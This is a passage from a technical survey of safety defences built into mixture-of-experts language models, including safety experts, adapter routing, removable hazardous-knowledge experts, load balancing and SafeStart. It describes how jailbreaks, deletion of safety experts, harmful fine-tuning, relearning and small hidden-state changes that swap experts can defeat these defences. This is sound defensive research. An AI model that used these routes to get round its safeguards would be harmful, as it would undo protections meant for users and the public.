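The higher setting is a good trade-off for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. The model gains 16 points on WildJailbreak but declines about 4 percent more of the harmless questions.

General ability hardly depends on the setting. Llama-3.1-8B's scores on knowledge, coding and mathematics stayed within about a point between 0.25 and 1, even though at 1 the safety experts should produce nearly all the expert output in the converted layers. The safety experts began as copies of the general expert and seem to have kept most of its abilities. The router may therefore matter much more for avoiding needless refusals than for preserving skills.

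### What the setting does not guarantee

The safety temperature influences the router's decision but does not determine it. Suppose a jailbreak makes the router favour the general expert by 3. With $C = 3$, the maximum setting reduces that lead by 2, so the general expert is still ahead by 1. Dividing by almost zero then gives it nearly all of the output, and the operator gets the original model's behaviour even at the highest safety setting. A larger $C$ would prevent this for the same prompt. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that routing and behaviour also depend on the learned logits and have to be tested.

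Choosing a safety expert doesn't guarantee a refusal either. At a setting of 0.8, Llama-3-8B still gave the worst kind of answer to 20 percent of ReNeLLM prompts. The setting is not the probability that an answer will be safe.

An operator can also lower the safety setting. Asked for a software exploit against a utility company, R1-Distill-Llama-8B described an attack at a setting of 0.1, gave a non-actionable explanation at 0.5 and refused at 1. Anyone who downloads the model can delete the safety experts and their routers. This restores the original dense model exactly, because training never changed its parameters.

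The added experts offer some protection when the person fine-tuning the model cooperates. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on nine parts mathematics to one part harmful data. Safety on WildJailbreak fell from 77.6 to 33.6 percent in the conventionally safety-trained version, but only from 90.8 to 76.8 percent with UpSafe°C. They kept the safety experts and routers frozen when fine-tuning the UpSafe°C version, which an attacker wouldn't do.

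### A router over experts trained on harmful answers

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, reverse the assignment. Their method shares the name SafeMoE with Kim and colleagues' penalty on routing drift but is unrelated to it. They argue that harmful answers contain useful knowledge about sensitive subjects, and that training models to refuse leaves this knowledge unused. For example, someone who asks how to dump industrial wastewater unnoticed could get an explanation of the risks and of cheaper legal treatment instead of a bare refusal.

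They start with Mistral-7B and train a separate LoRA adapter on harmful answers from each category, such as cybercrime or economic crime. The largest version has 18 adapters. They then freeze the adapters and train a router in each layer on safe, informative answers. GPT-4 wrote 200 of these for each of four categories, though it refused about 75 percent of the time and the team had to keep asking. For an input $x$, a layer with original weights $W$ computes

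$$h = Wx + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, B_i A_i x$$

where $B_i A_i$ is the change made by adapter $i$, and $S$ contains the two adapters with the highest scores. Their weights $g_i$ add up to 1, so the router can't leave the adapters out. On every token, it has to use experts trained on harmful answers.

Across all categories, the share of safe answers rose from 17.4 percent in the original model to 90.8 percent with 18 adapters. Safety also improved in categories where the router's training data contained no safe answers. Training on only 80 safe answers was enough to raise the share to 82.7 percent.

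The next table compares the four-adapter version with several controls, using averages over the four categories that supplied the safe answers. GPT-4o judged the outputs for safety and rated the safe ones for informativeness from 1 to 10.

| Version | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 16% | 5.4 |
| Adapters trained on harmful answers | 83% | 7.5 |
| Adapters trained on a fixed refusal | 99.5% | 5.2 |
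| Adapters trained on safe answers | 88% | 8.2 |
| Adapters trained on medicine, finance and similar subjects | 16% | 2.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 800 safe answers | 16% | 1.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 safe answers | 74% | 6.5 |

Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that the harmful data supplies knowledge that ordinary subject data lacks. Another explanation is that the harmful-answer adapters learned to answer the same kind of question as the test, while the medical and financial adapters learned from quite different text. Training control adapters on harmless answers to ordinary questions in the same format would help distinguish these explanations.

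The ordinary fine-tuning baseline also looks weak. Training on 800 safe answers left the model no safer and far less informative, which suggests the training settings were poor.

Adapters trained on 8,000 safe answers did better than those trained on harmful ones. Building experts from harmful data therefore makes sense mainly when a developer can't afford enough safe answers.

### Why the unsafe experts are risky

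With UpSafe°C, the router can send a harmful request to experts trained to respond safely. In the adapter method, none of the experts has learned to respond safely, so safe behaviour has to come from how the router uses them together.

Hashemzadeh and colleagues tested how fragile this is by allowing only one adapter at a time. In one version, the router chose an adapter for each token at the first layer and used it in all later layers, and 84 percent of the answers were safe. When the router instead chose once, at the last token of the prompt, and kept that adapter for the whole answer, the output became unsafe.

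With this method, safety depends on the router choosing well throughout an answer. Perhaps it avoids an adapter at tokens where the adapter would add harmful detail and uses it elsewhere.

The large version still answered 14.7 percent of requests about drugs and weapons unsafely, and 19.3 percent of those about national security. In a test with PAIR, which uses another language model to repeatedly rewrite a prompt, attacks succeeded on 25 percent of requests from the training dataset's categories and 1 percent of HarmBench requests. The 1 percent figure can't be taken at face value, because 17.5 percent of answers to unmodified HarmBench requests in the same paper were unsafe. The two tests probably counted harmful answers differently.

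Releasing the parameters would also let an attacker ignore the router and keep the cybercrime adapter switched on, without collecting any data or doing any training. This may not add much capability, because harmful fine-tuning already takes little effort and the original Mistral-7B answers most harmful requests. But it would give attackers a set of adapters sorted by type of harm.

### REX moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts

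Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, also give harmful material its own experts, but remove those experts before releasing the model. Their method, REX, targets the model's knowledge instead of its refusals. It aims to produce a public model that can't supply certain hazardous information and a complete model for authorised users, such as biosecurity researchers.

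The method begins with expert expansion. Jin and colleagues count how often each expert runs on hazardous text and on general web text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference, along with their rows in the router. Such counts are a doubtful way to find refusal experts because routing mostly follows the subject, but here the team wants to isolate a subject. They also scale the original experts' outputs by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7, to weaken the hazardous knowledge left in them without destroying their general usefulness.

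Selective gradient masking then lets hazardous text update only the new experts and general text update only the original ones. Both kinds of text can update the router. On general text, the new experts also get logits of minus infinity, so the model has to learn to work without them. The original experts receive no further training on the hazardous material, so the team expects them to forget it gradually.

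Routing differentiation teaches the router to separate the two kinds of text. Let $\bar{m}$ be the average share of the selected experts' weight that goes to the new experts. One loss pushes it above a floor $a$ on hazardous text and below a ceiling $b$ on general text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_h \max(0,\; a - \bar{m}) & \text{on hazardous text} \\ \lambda_g \max(0,\; \bar{m} - b) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

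In most experiments, $a$ is 0.75 and $b$ is 0.02, and $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_g$ set the strength of the two parts. A low average doesn't stop the router from selecting a new expert with a small weight, so another loss compares the logits directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.1 - (s_K - h_{\max})\big)$$

Here $s_K$ is the lowest logit that would still be selected among the original experts, and $h_{\max}$ is the highest logit of any new expert. If $s_K$ is 1.5 and $h_{\max}$ is 1.45, the new expert misses selection by 0.05, and the loss is 0.05. The loss falls to zero once $h_{\max}$ is 1.4 or less.

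After this training, the team removes the new experts and cleans up what remains. The cleanup uses RMU, an existing unlearning method that changes a few early layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}} \|z - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{general}} \|z - z_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

The first term pushes the hidden state $z$ on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, which makes the hidden state useless to later layers. The second term keeps the hidden state on general text close to $z_{\text{ref}}$, its value before the cleanup.

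Finally, Jin and colleagues put the new experts back, fine-tune the complete model to follow instructions, and remove them again for the public release. They expect the router to send hazardous material to these experts during fine-tuning, so that removing them also removes anything the model learned from it.

### How much knowledge remains?

The team tested three mixture-of-experts models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would give a score of 25 percent. The last two columns show the scores after the same fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instruction data, with the new experts either left in place or removed beforehand.

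| Model and subject | Original | New experts removed | After cleanup | Fine-tuned, then removed | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 35.9 |
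| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 |

Removing the experts did much less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that removal lowers Qwen3.5's biology score by 48.4 points, from 80.8 to 32.4, but that comparison comes after RMU was applied to the rest of the model. Before RMU, removal lowered the score by only 18.9 points, to 62.9. Across the three models, removal and the training before it eliminated only 16 to 35 percent of the original models' lead over random guessing on biology before RMU.

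The knowledge was therefore copied rather than relocated. In four of the six experiments, the team set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so these experts remained slightly noisy copies of the source experts throughout this stage. The important measure is how much of the copied knowledge the rest of the model forgot.

The new experts do carry relevant knowledge, though. Removing them from Intern-S2 reduced its biology score to 64.3 percent, while the score averaged 78.9 percent over five attempts when the team instead removed the same number of randomly chosen original experts. Most studies of safety-critical experts lack this kind of comparison with random removal.

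Relocation also improved on RMU alone. The original Qwen3.5 scored 41.6 percent on biology after the same RMU cleanup, compared with 32.4 percent after removal and cleanup together.

The models kept most of their general ability. After the biology cleanup, scores on MMLU fell by 4.0 to 5.6 points, and more than half of the loss came from biology and health questions. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 86.9 to 66.9 percent on those questions, but only from 81.7 to 79.0 percent on everything else, so the public model would be noticeably worse for a medical student. The damage sometimes extended beyond related subjects. In the cybersecurity experiment, Gemma 4's score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 71.4 to 53.6 percent.

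### Was relearning tested?

Jin and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning but not deliberate relearning, in which an attacker trains the public model on hazardous text. They claim that REX preserves the removal under later fine-tuning, but the best results come from fine-tuning with the new experts present and removing them afterwards. Only the developer can do this, because people who download the public model don't have those experts.

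The last column of the table is closer to what those people would do. It shows biology scores of 55.7 to 64.6 percent, which is 57 to 68 percent of the original models' lead over guessing. The instruction data excluded life-science material, so it probably didn't teach the models much biology. More likely, the knowledge was still in the remaining parameters, and fine-tuning undid the cleanup that had suppressed it.

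REX still did better than RMU alone, which ended at 71.5 to 81.0 percent after the same fine-tuning. But an attacker with relevant text would probably recover more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the experiments don't show how quickly.

### What happens when the router chooses wrongly?

When the router in UpSafe°C mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, it gives most of the weight to the general expert. Since each converted layer selects two experts and only one is general, at least one safety expert always runs, but its weight can be close to zero. The model then behaves roughly like the original, which may still refuse. If the router instead sends a harmless request to the safety experts, the user may get a needless refusal. Neither mistake makes the model much more dangerous than it was before the conversion.

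The adapter method has no such fallback. A routing mistake selects another expert trained on harmful answers, and the test with a fixed adapter shows how bad the results can be. The same mistake would be much less serious if the experts were trained on safe answers.

The public version of REX has the hazardous experts removed, so the router can't choose them and even an attacker with full access can't switch them back on. Removing the experts is a stronger guarantee than training a router to avoid them, but it covers only knowledge that isn't also stored elsewhere. A question about a dangerous pathogen still goes to the original experts, which can answer many such questions after ordinary fine-tuning.

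Routing mistakes before release matter too. After relocation, the new experts received 65 to 76 percent of the routing weight on hazardous biology text and 35 to 47 percent on cybersecurity text. The rest went to experts that stay in the public model. The final fine-tuning has no gradient masks, so any hazardous material in its data could also train those experts, and removing the new experts wouldn't undo that training.

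## What do routing constraints cost in load balance, speed and capability?

Sending harmful requests to particular experts gives those experts more tokens to process. Developers normally train the router to avoid this concentration, so a safety constraint can work against the rest of the training and slow the model down in use. How serious these problems are depends mainly on how many tokens the constraint affects.

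### Why models balance load

Without some pressure towards balance, a router tends to settle on a few experts early in training. An expert that runs more often gets more training, which makes it more useful, so the router selects it even more often. The other experts learn little, and much of the model goes to waste. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) call this routing collapse in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*.

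Imbalance also slows the model down. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and a layer can't finish before its busiest processor does. Speed therefore depends more on the load on each processor than on the load on each expert, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A busy expert slows the layer less if it shares a processor with lightly used ones.

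Some systems limit the number of tokens an expert can take. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) sets this limit by dividing the number of tokens in a batch by the number of experts, then multiplying by a capacity factor to add a margin. Tokens above the limit skip the expert, and their hidden state passes to the next layer unchanged. The model selects one expert per token, but the rule extends easily to two.

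In a layer with eight experts that selects two per token, a batch of 800 tokens produces 1,600 assignments, or an average of 200 per expert. A capacity factor of 1.25 limits each expert to 250 tokens. If software forces all 800 tokens to use the same safety expert, 550 of them never reach it. The constraint then fails for 69 percent of the tokens, even though the router selected the right expert for all of them. A system that never drops tokens would process all 800 but take longer.

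### Two ways to keep the load even

The usual remedy is an extra training loss. Fedus and colleagues simplified an idea from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), and Wang and colleagues write it in a form that works for any number of selected experts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\,(f_1 P_1 + f_2 P_2 + \dots + f_N P_N)$$

$$f_i = \frac{c_i}{kT/N}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of the $T$ tokens that select expert $i$, and $P_i$ is that expert's average routing weight. An even share would be $kT/N$ tokens, so $f_i$ is the expert's load as a multiple of that share. When the load is even, every $f_i$ is 1 and the balance term, which is the sum, is also 1. Training can't adjust $f_i$ directly because a token either selects an expert or doesn't. The loss acts through $P_i$ instead, and it pushes down hardest on the routing weights of the busiest experts. Fedus and colleagues set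 $\alpha$ to 0.01.

*OLMoE* (2024) reports that a small open model learned better with the load-balancing loss than without it. It also calls removing the loss an important direction for research, because the loss makes the model use all its experts about equally. Wang and colleagues found that a small weight $\alpha$ on the loss leaves the load uneven, while a large one makes the model worse.

Their alternative adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score $s_i$ when the router selects experts, and adjusts it after every batch:

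$$S = \text{Top-}k(s_i + b_i), \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\, \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

An expert's bias falls by a small step $u$ if the expert received more tokens ($c_i$) than average ($\bar{c}$), and rises if it received fewer. The bias affects only which experts run, since the weights in the output still come from the original scores.

Wang and colleagues measure imbalance by the maximal violation (MaxVio), which is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds its fair share. In a model with 1 billion parameters, MaxVio was 0.72 with the balancing loss and 0.04 with the bias. Perplexity was also slightly better with the bias, at 9.50 rather than 9.56. DeepSeek (2024) adopted the bias for DeepSeek-V3 and kept a very weak balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

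The balancing bias resembles the one MASCing uses for safety, and the two could conflict. If safety training raises an expert's score by 0.2 on every token, a balancing bias that falls by 0.001 per step can cancel the increase in 200 steps.

The conflict is much milder if only harmful tokens are affected. Suppose 2 percent of tokens are harmful and all of them go to one expert in the eight-expert layer. That expert will have its fair share of the load if it processes 23.5 percent of the other tokens instead of 25 percent. The bias can restore balance by moving a few harmless tokens to other experts, provided the expert's lead on harmful tokens is large enough that they still go to it after the adjustment.

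### Forcing one expert out of eight

When load is even, each of the eight experts runs on a quarter of the tokens and receives an eighth of the assignments. An expert forced on every token receives half of them, which is four times its fair share. The other seven divide the rest. If the average routing weights match these shares, the balance term is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} f_i P_i = 4 \cdot \frac{1}{2} + 7 \cdot \frac{4}{7} \cdot \frac{1}{14} \approx 2.29$$

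If the constraint forces only a fraction $h$ of the tokens to use the expert, the expert's load is $1 + 3h$ times its fair share and the balance term is $1 + \tfrac{9}{7}h^2$.

| Tokens on which the expert is forced | Its load, as a multiple of its fair share | Balance term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2% | 1.06 | 1.0005 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 1.013 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.32 |
| All | 4.00 | 2.29 |

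A constraint that acts only on harmful requests therefore barely worsens load balance, speed or capability on average, as long as such requests are rare. This reasoning doesn't apply to SteerMoE, whose rule acts on every token.

The problem is worse in most current models than in the example. A forced expert receives $N/k$ times its fair share of tokens, and this ratio is 4 in Mixtral, 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 64 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

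The balance term can also fail to reflect the overload. SteerMoE sets a promoted expert's score only 0.01 above the highest in its layer. If the router otherwise scores the eight experts equally, the promoted one has a routing weight of 12.6 percent, and the balance term is 1.004 even though the expert runs on every token. Operators have to count tokens to measure the load. MaxVio, which is calculated from those counts, would be 3.

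### A batch full of harmful requests

Averages can hide a short overload. Suppose again that 2 percent of tokens are harmful, and that they arrive together and fill one batch in 50. In that batch, the safety expert has four times its fair share of tokens. If that expert has a device to itself and its running time is proportional to its tokens, the experts in that layer take four times as long as they would with an even load. The other 49 batches run normally, and the balance term computed over all 50 is still 1.0005.

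When serving DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek places extra copies of busy experts on other processors and periodically updates which experts it copies, for example every ten minutes. This should handle a lasting change in load, such as one caused by an operator switching on SteerMoE, but a burst of harmful requests could be over before the next update.

Overload matters less when a model handles only a few requests at once. *SafeStart* explains that generation speed then depends mostly on how quickly the processor can read the experts' parameters from memory, and that it reads each expert only once however many tokens use it. With four tokens choosing two of eight experts at random, the processor reads about 5.5 different experts on average. If all four have to use the same safety expert, it reads about 4.2. Forcing an expert might therefore make generation slightly faster on a single processor. The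 slowdown is mainly a problem for large services that spread experts over many devices.

### Balancing over larger batches

How texts are grouped also matters in training. Developers usually divide each training batch into micro-batches of only a few texts and calculate the balancing loss separately for each. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is too strict. If a micro-batch contains only code, the loss pushes its tokens evenly towards all the experts, so no expert can specialise in code. They propose adding up each expert's token count over the whole batch before calculating the loss.

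The same argument applies to harmful requests. If one of 50 micro-batches contains only harmful requests, the balance term averages 1.026 when calculated separately for each micro-batch, and is 1.0005 when calculated over the whole batch. The loss penalises the excess over 1, which is 50 times larger when the term is calculated per micro-batch.

Safety training on harmful prompts alone can easily produce micro-batches like this. When half the tokens in a micro-batch are harmless, the excess is a quarter of what it is when all of them are harmful.

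Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with both versions of the loss. In the middle-sized model, with 15 billion parameters, balancing over larger batches raised accuracy from 48.1 to 54.3 percent on GSM8K and from 60.0 to 60.8 percent on MMLU. Experts also specialised more clearly by subject. With micro-batch balancing, no expert ran on more than 15 percent of the tokens in mathematics or code, while with larger batches many ran on more than 20 percent of the mathematics tokens.

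The larger batch helped more by including more varied texts than by giving a more precise estimate of each expert's load. The team tested this by calculating the loss from a random sample of the whole batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. The results were almost as good as with the whole batch.

The new version made training of the largest model 5.8 percent slower, at 1.64 seconds per step instead of 1.55. About 1 percent came from communication between processors and most of the rest from uneven load within micro-batches. Adding back a very weak micro-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A developer could try the same compromise when training a model that has a safety expert.

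Switching to the larger batch after a tenth of the training captured only about half of the improvement in perplexity, and switching from the larger batch to micro-batches halfway through lost nearly all of it. This is a reason for caution in safety training, because a stricter balancing rule than the original one could disturb routes that the model already relies on. But Qiu and colleagues studied only the initial training, so the effect on a finished model may differ.

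### Does balance prevent specialisation?

*Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies the conflict during fine-tuning, when the data cover a narrower range of subjects. It describes a vicious circle in which the balancing loss sends similar tokens to different experts, the experts become more alike, and the router then has less basis for choosing between them.

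According to *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025), the balancing loss makes the router's preferences less distinct, and tokens near a boundary may switch between experts during training. The router's flatter scores may matter more for safety than the load itself, because a small change in wording could drop a safety expert that was only just selected.

Guo and colleagues keep the balancing loss and add two others. An orthogonality loss penalises the selected experts for producing similar outputs. A variance loss rewards the router for treating tokens differently:

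$$\mathcal{L}_v = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N} (s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j)^2$$

$s_{ij}$ is the routing weight of expert $j$ on token $i$, and $\bar{s}_j$ is its average. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.125 on every token, while another has 0.9 on the 2 percent of tokens that are harmful and 0.109 on the rest. Both experts average 0.125 and so have the same $P_i$, but the variance loss favours the second. A router can therefore spread weight evenly on average and still strongly favour particular experts on harmful requests.

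The measurements support this to some extent. When the team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MaxVio settled at 2.48 with the balancing loss and 6.14 without it, and adding the other two losses to the balancing loss barely changed it. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 44.8 to 50.9 percent. But the absolute scores are strange, because the best version scored only 35.6 percent on MMLU, while *MESA* reports 54.1 percent for the original chat model. The evaluations may differ, or the baseline could be weak.

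Even fine-tuning with a balancing loss can leave the load quite uneven, since a MaxVio of 2.48 means the busiest expert handles about 3.5 times its fair share. Forcing an expert on every token would be much worse. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects 6 of 64 routed experts per token, that expert would handle 10.7 times its fair share.

### The fixed cost of a shared expert

A shared expert also runs on every token, but it avoids this problem because its load is known in advance. A batch full of harmful requests gives it the same amount of work as any other batch, so engineers can plan the hardware around it. When DeepSeek-V3 generates text, DeepSeek treats the shared expert as a routed expert that receives every token. Of the 320 processors in the smallest configuration for this stage, 64 hold shared experts and extra copies of heavily used experts.

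Adding a shared expert to a model that lacks one increases computation on every request, including harmless ones. If the shared expert is as large as a routed expert, the eight-expert layer runs three experts per token instead of two, which is 50 percent more expert computation. In a layer that selects eight routed experts per token, the increase is 12.5 percent.

SEAL avoids this drawback because it trains shared experts that the model already has. Meng and colleagues also required the defence to leave the router, routed experts and serving software unchanged, which should make it easy to adopt.

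UpSafe°C adds computation because each of its three converted layers runs two full-size feed-forward networks per token instead of one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the total rises from 32 networks per token to 35, which is about 9 percent more feed-forward computation. The model also has to store nine additional networks.

### Running fewer experts can weaken refusal

*SafeStart* examines how making a model faster can reduce its safety, rather than how safety constraints slow it down. Operators can speed up a model by lowering the number of experts it selects, which takes a one-line change in common serving software. They usually check that the model is still accurate, but not that it still refuses harmful requests.

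Keeping about two thirds of the selected experts made generation 15 to 28 percent faster on six models when they handled eight requests at a time. With 128 requests at a time, the gain was at most 5 percent on four of the six models, because a large batch uses almost every expert anyway.

The team tested refusal with a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers. Harmful compliance rose significantly on three of the seven models in the main test, by 6.6 to 18.4 percentage points. Two others became somewhat safer.

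Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, since MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points. An over-refusal test might even have looked encouraging, since Qwen1.5-MoE refused 18.8 percent of harmless requests with fewer experts, down from 24.0 percent.

Loss of general ability doesn't explain the effect. A version of Qwen1.5-MoE that stores its parameters less precisely lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but its harmful compliance fell by 8.5 points.

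Most of the damage happens by the first token of the answer. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 answers changed from safe to harmful, and 92 of them differed from the original answers at the first token. Using fewer experts only while the model processed the prompt and produced that token reproduced 91 percent of the increase in harmful answers on Qwen1.5-MoE and 62 percent on OLMoE.

SafeStart addresses this by running the full number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and the reduced number afterwards. The table shows how much harmful compliance changed from the original model, in percentage points. The held-out requests were not used in the design.

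| Model | Fewer experts | With SafeStart | Fewer experts, held-out requests | With SafeStart, held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +18.4 | −0.6 | +21.4 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +6.6 | +0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |
| OLMoE | +9.5 | +1.3 | +10.3 | +0.8 |

This is strong evidence that the remedy works on these models and against this jailbreak, although almost half of the increase remained on DeepSeek-V2-Lite's held-out requests.

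SafeStart kept at least 85 percent of the gain in generation speed with 8 or 32 requests at a time. In a simulation of live traffic on Qwen1.5-MoE, it kept only 60 to 65 percent. This was partly because the model with fewer experts wrote shorter answers, which freed the processor sooner. When every answer had the same length, SafeStart kept 72 to 83 percent. It also loses any time saved on reading the prompt.

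SafeStart can miss a decision that the model makes after the eight protected tokens. When a jailbreak dictated the opening words of the answer, harmful compliance on Ling-lite rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 points without it. The dictated words took up some or all of the protected tokens before the model began choosing its own words.

A safety constraint could act during the same short period, as MASCing's mask does by applying only to the prompt. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 400, forcing a safety expert on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer would affect 22 percent of the tokens. In the eight-expert layer, this would lower the expert's average load from 4 to about 1.6 times its fair share. The expert would still be overloaded during prompt processing, because servers usually process a whole prompt in one pass.

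### Capability and needless refusals

Users are more likely to notice lost accuracy and needless refusals than an uneven load. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points. The benchmarks differ between methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Models | Average capability | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerMoE, as tested by Liang and colleagues | OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |
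| MASCing | seven models | −3.8 | +3.3 |
| RASA, trained on three jailbreaks | Qwen3-30B-A3B | +3 | +19 |
| MESA | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +2.4 | not measured |
| MESA | Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.5 | not measured |
| SEAL | four models | −0.4 to −0.7 | not measured |
| UpSafe°C | six models | +1.7 | +8.1 |

None of these methods reduced capability much on average. In *MESA*, ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered the average over the same six benchmarks by 10.5 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 14.1 points on Qwen3, so training selected parts of a model seems to preserve capability much better than training all of it. MESA's own method lowered the Qwen3 average by 1.5 points, but scores fell by 6.2 points on the programming benchmark MBPP+ and 4.6 points on the science benchmark GPQA.

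The larger drawback of RASA and UpSafe°C was an increase in needless refusals, which occurred even though average capability improved. Without refusal figures for MESA and SEAL, we can't tell whether they have the same problem.

SafeMoE and REX don't fit this comparison. SafeMoE protects a model during fine-tuning for another task, and it barely affected the task score or training time. REX is meant to remove some of the knowledge that the benchmarks test.

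The effect on load balance is much less clear. MESA criticises ordinary safety training for disrupting load balance, but its main results compare only safety and accuracy, so they can't show whether its own routing targets keep the load even. The accuracy and refusal scores for SteerMoE and MASCing don't measure load balance either.

The designs suggest that SteerMoE's forced selections are the most likely to unbalance the load. SafeMoE tries to preserve the original routes, so it should change the load very little, and SEAL doesn't train the router. Before using forced selections in a large service, an operator would need to measure MaxVio and response times on ordinary traffic and again on a batch of only harmful requests.

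## Do the constraints hold against adversarial inputs?

Most of the safety scores so far come from fixed sets of prompts not adapted to the defence. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker knows the defence and targets it. This attacker can exploit top-k selection, which either runs an expert or leaves it out, so a very small change in the hidden state can replace one expert with another.

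### How small a change can swap two experts?

In the four-expert layer from earlier, a harmful request gives expert 2 a logit of 1.5 and expert 3 a logit of 1.4, so expert 2 takes the last place. Let $m$ be the gap between them, here 0.1, and let $w_2$ and $w_3$ be their router vectors, the rows of the matrix $W_r$ that produce their scores. If the hidden state changes from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the gap becomes

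$$m + (w_2 - w_3) \cdot \delta$$

The experts swap once this falls below zero. The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so a swap requires a change of at least

$$\|\delta\| \geq \frac{m}{\|w_2 - w_3\|}$$

If the two router vectors differ by a vector of length 0.5, the smallest change that closes the gap has length 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and points in the direction of $w_3 - w_2$.

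The pair of experts with the closest logits isn't always the easiest to swap. Expert 1 leads expert 3 by 0.6, but if their router vectors differ by a length of 4, a change of 0.15 (0.6 / 4) is enough for expert 3 to overtake it. The smallest change that alters the selection is the minimum of this distance over every pair of a selected and an unselected expert. Any shorter change provably leaves the layer's selection unchanged.

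Whether a change of 0.2 is small depends on the length of the hidden state. If the length is 10, the change is 2 percent. Scaling up the router doesn't help, because doubling all its parameters doubles both the gap and the distance between the router vectors.

Random noise is much less likely than an attacker to cause a particular swap. In a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, a random change typically has about 1/45 of its length in any given direction. A random change would therefore need a length of about 9 to close this gap, while an attacker who finds the right direction needs a change of length 0.2.

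### Why the bound does not cover text

The formula describes a change to the router's input in one layer, but an attacker who can only send prompts has to make that change by editing words. Replacing a word changes the hidden state in a discrete step, which attention and later layers can enlarge or shrink before it reaches a given router. The resulting change might be much larger than 0.2, and it might be in a direction that doesn't affect the selection. Perhaps no readable prompt produces the exact change that the formula describes.

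To turn the formula into a guarantee about text, a developer would need a limit on how far any permitted edit can move the hidden state in every layer. A jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt, so that limit would probably be too loose to be useful. None of the defences in this section has such a guarantee.

Swapping experts also doesn't necessarily change the answer, since the lowest-ranked of $k$ selected experts contributes at most $1/k$ of the routed output. Conversely, a jailbreak can change what the selected experts compute without changing which ones run.

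The constraints protect expert selection to different degrees. No prompt can remove a shared expert, or an expert that SteerMoE promotes if the operator promotes at most $k$ in that layer. A small bias offers less protection. Adding 0.2 to expert 3's logit puts it 0.1 ahead of expert 2, but a change of length 0.2 in the hidden state can reverse their order. SafeMoE's penalty keeps routing weights close to their original values, so a narrow gap between experts stays narrow.

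REX trains for a gap of 0.1 between logits to keep its removable experts from running on general text. A developer could use the same kind of loss to keep a safety expert selected on harmful requests. The loss would work better if it divided the gap by the distance between the router vectors, since that ratio determines how much change the selection can withstand.

### Evidence from image models

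Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before studying it in language models. An attack on an image classifier changes the pixels by no more than a fixed amount. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) examines whether mixture-of-experts models resist such changes better than dense models.

The Lipschitz constant measures a model's sensitivity as the largest change in output per unit of change in input. A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke states that a model with $P$ parameters that memorises $N$ examples of $D$ numbers each has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of $\sqrt{ND/P}$. More parameters lower this minimum, though they don't guarantee that a model reaches it. Mixture-of-experts models can add parameters with little extra computation, so they might gain robustness this way.

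Since top-k selection is discontinuous, Puigcerver and colleagues analysed a smooth version in which every expert runs and the routing weights mix their outputs. With two experts at equal weight, the router's contribution to the sensitivity is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\, |f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\; \|w_1 - w_2\|$$

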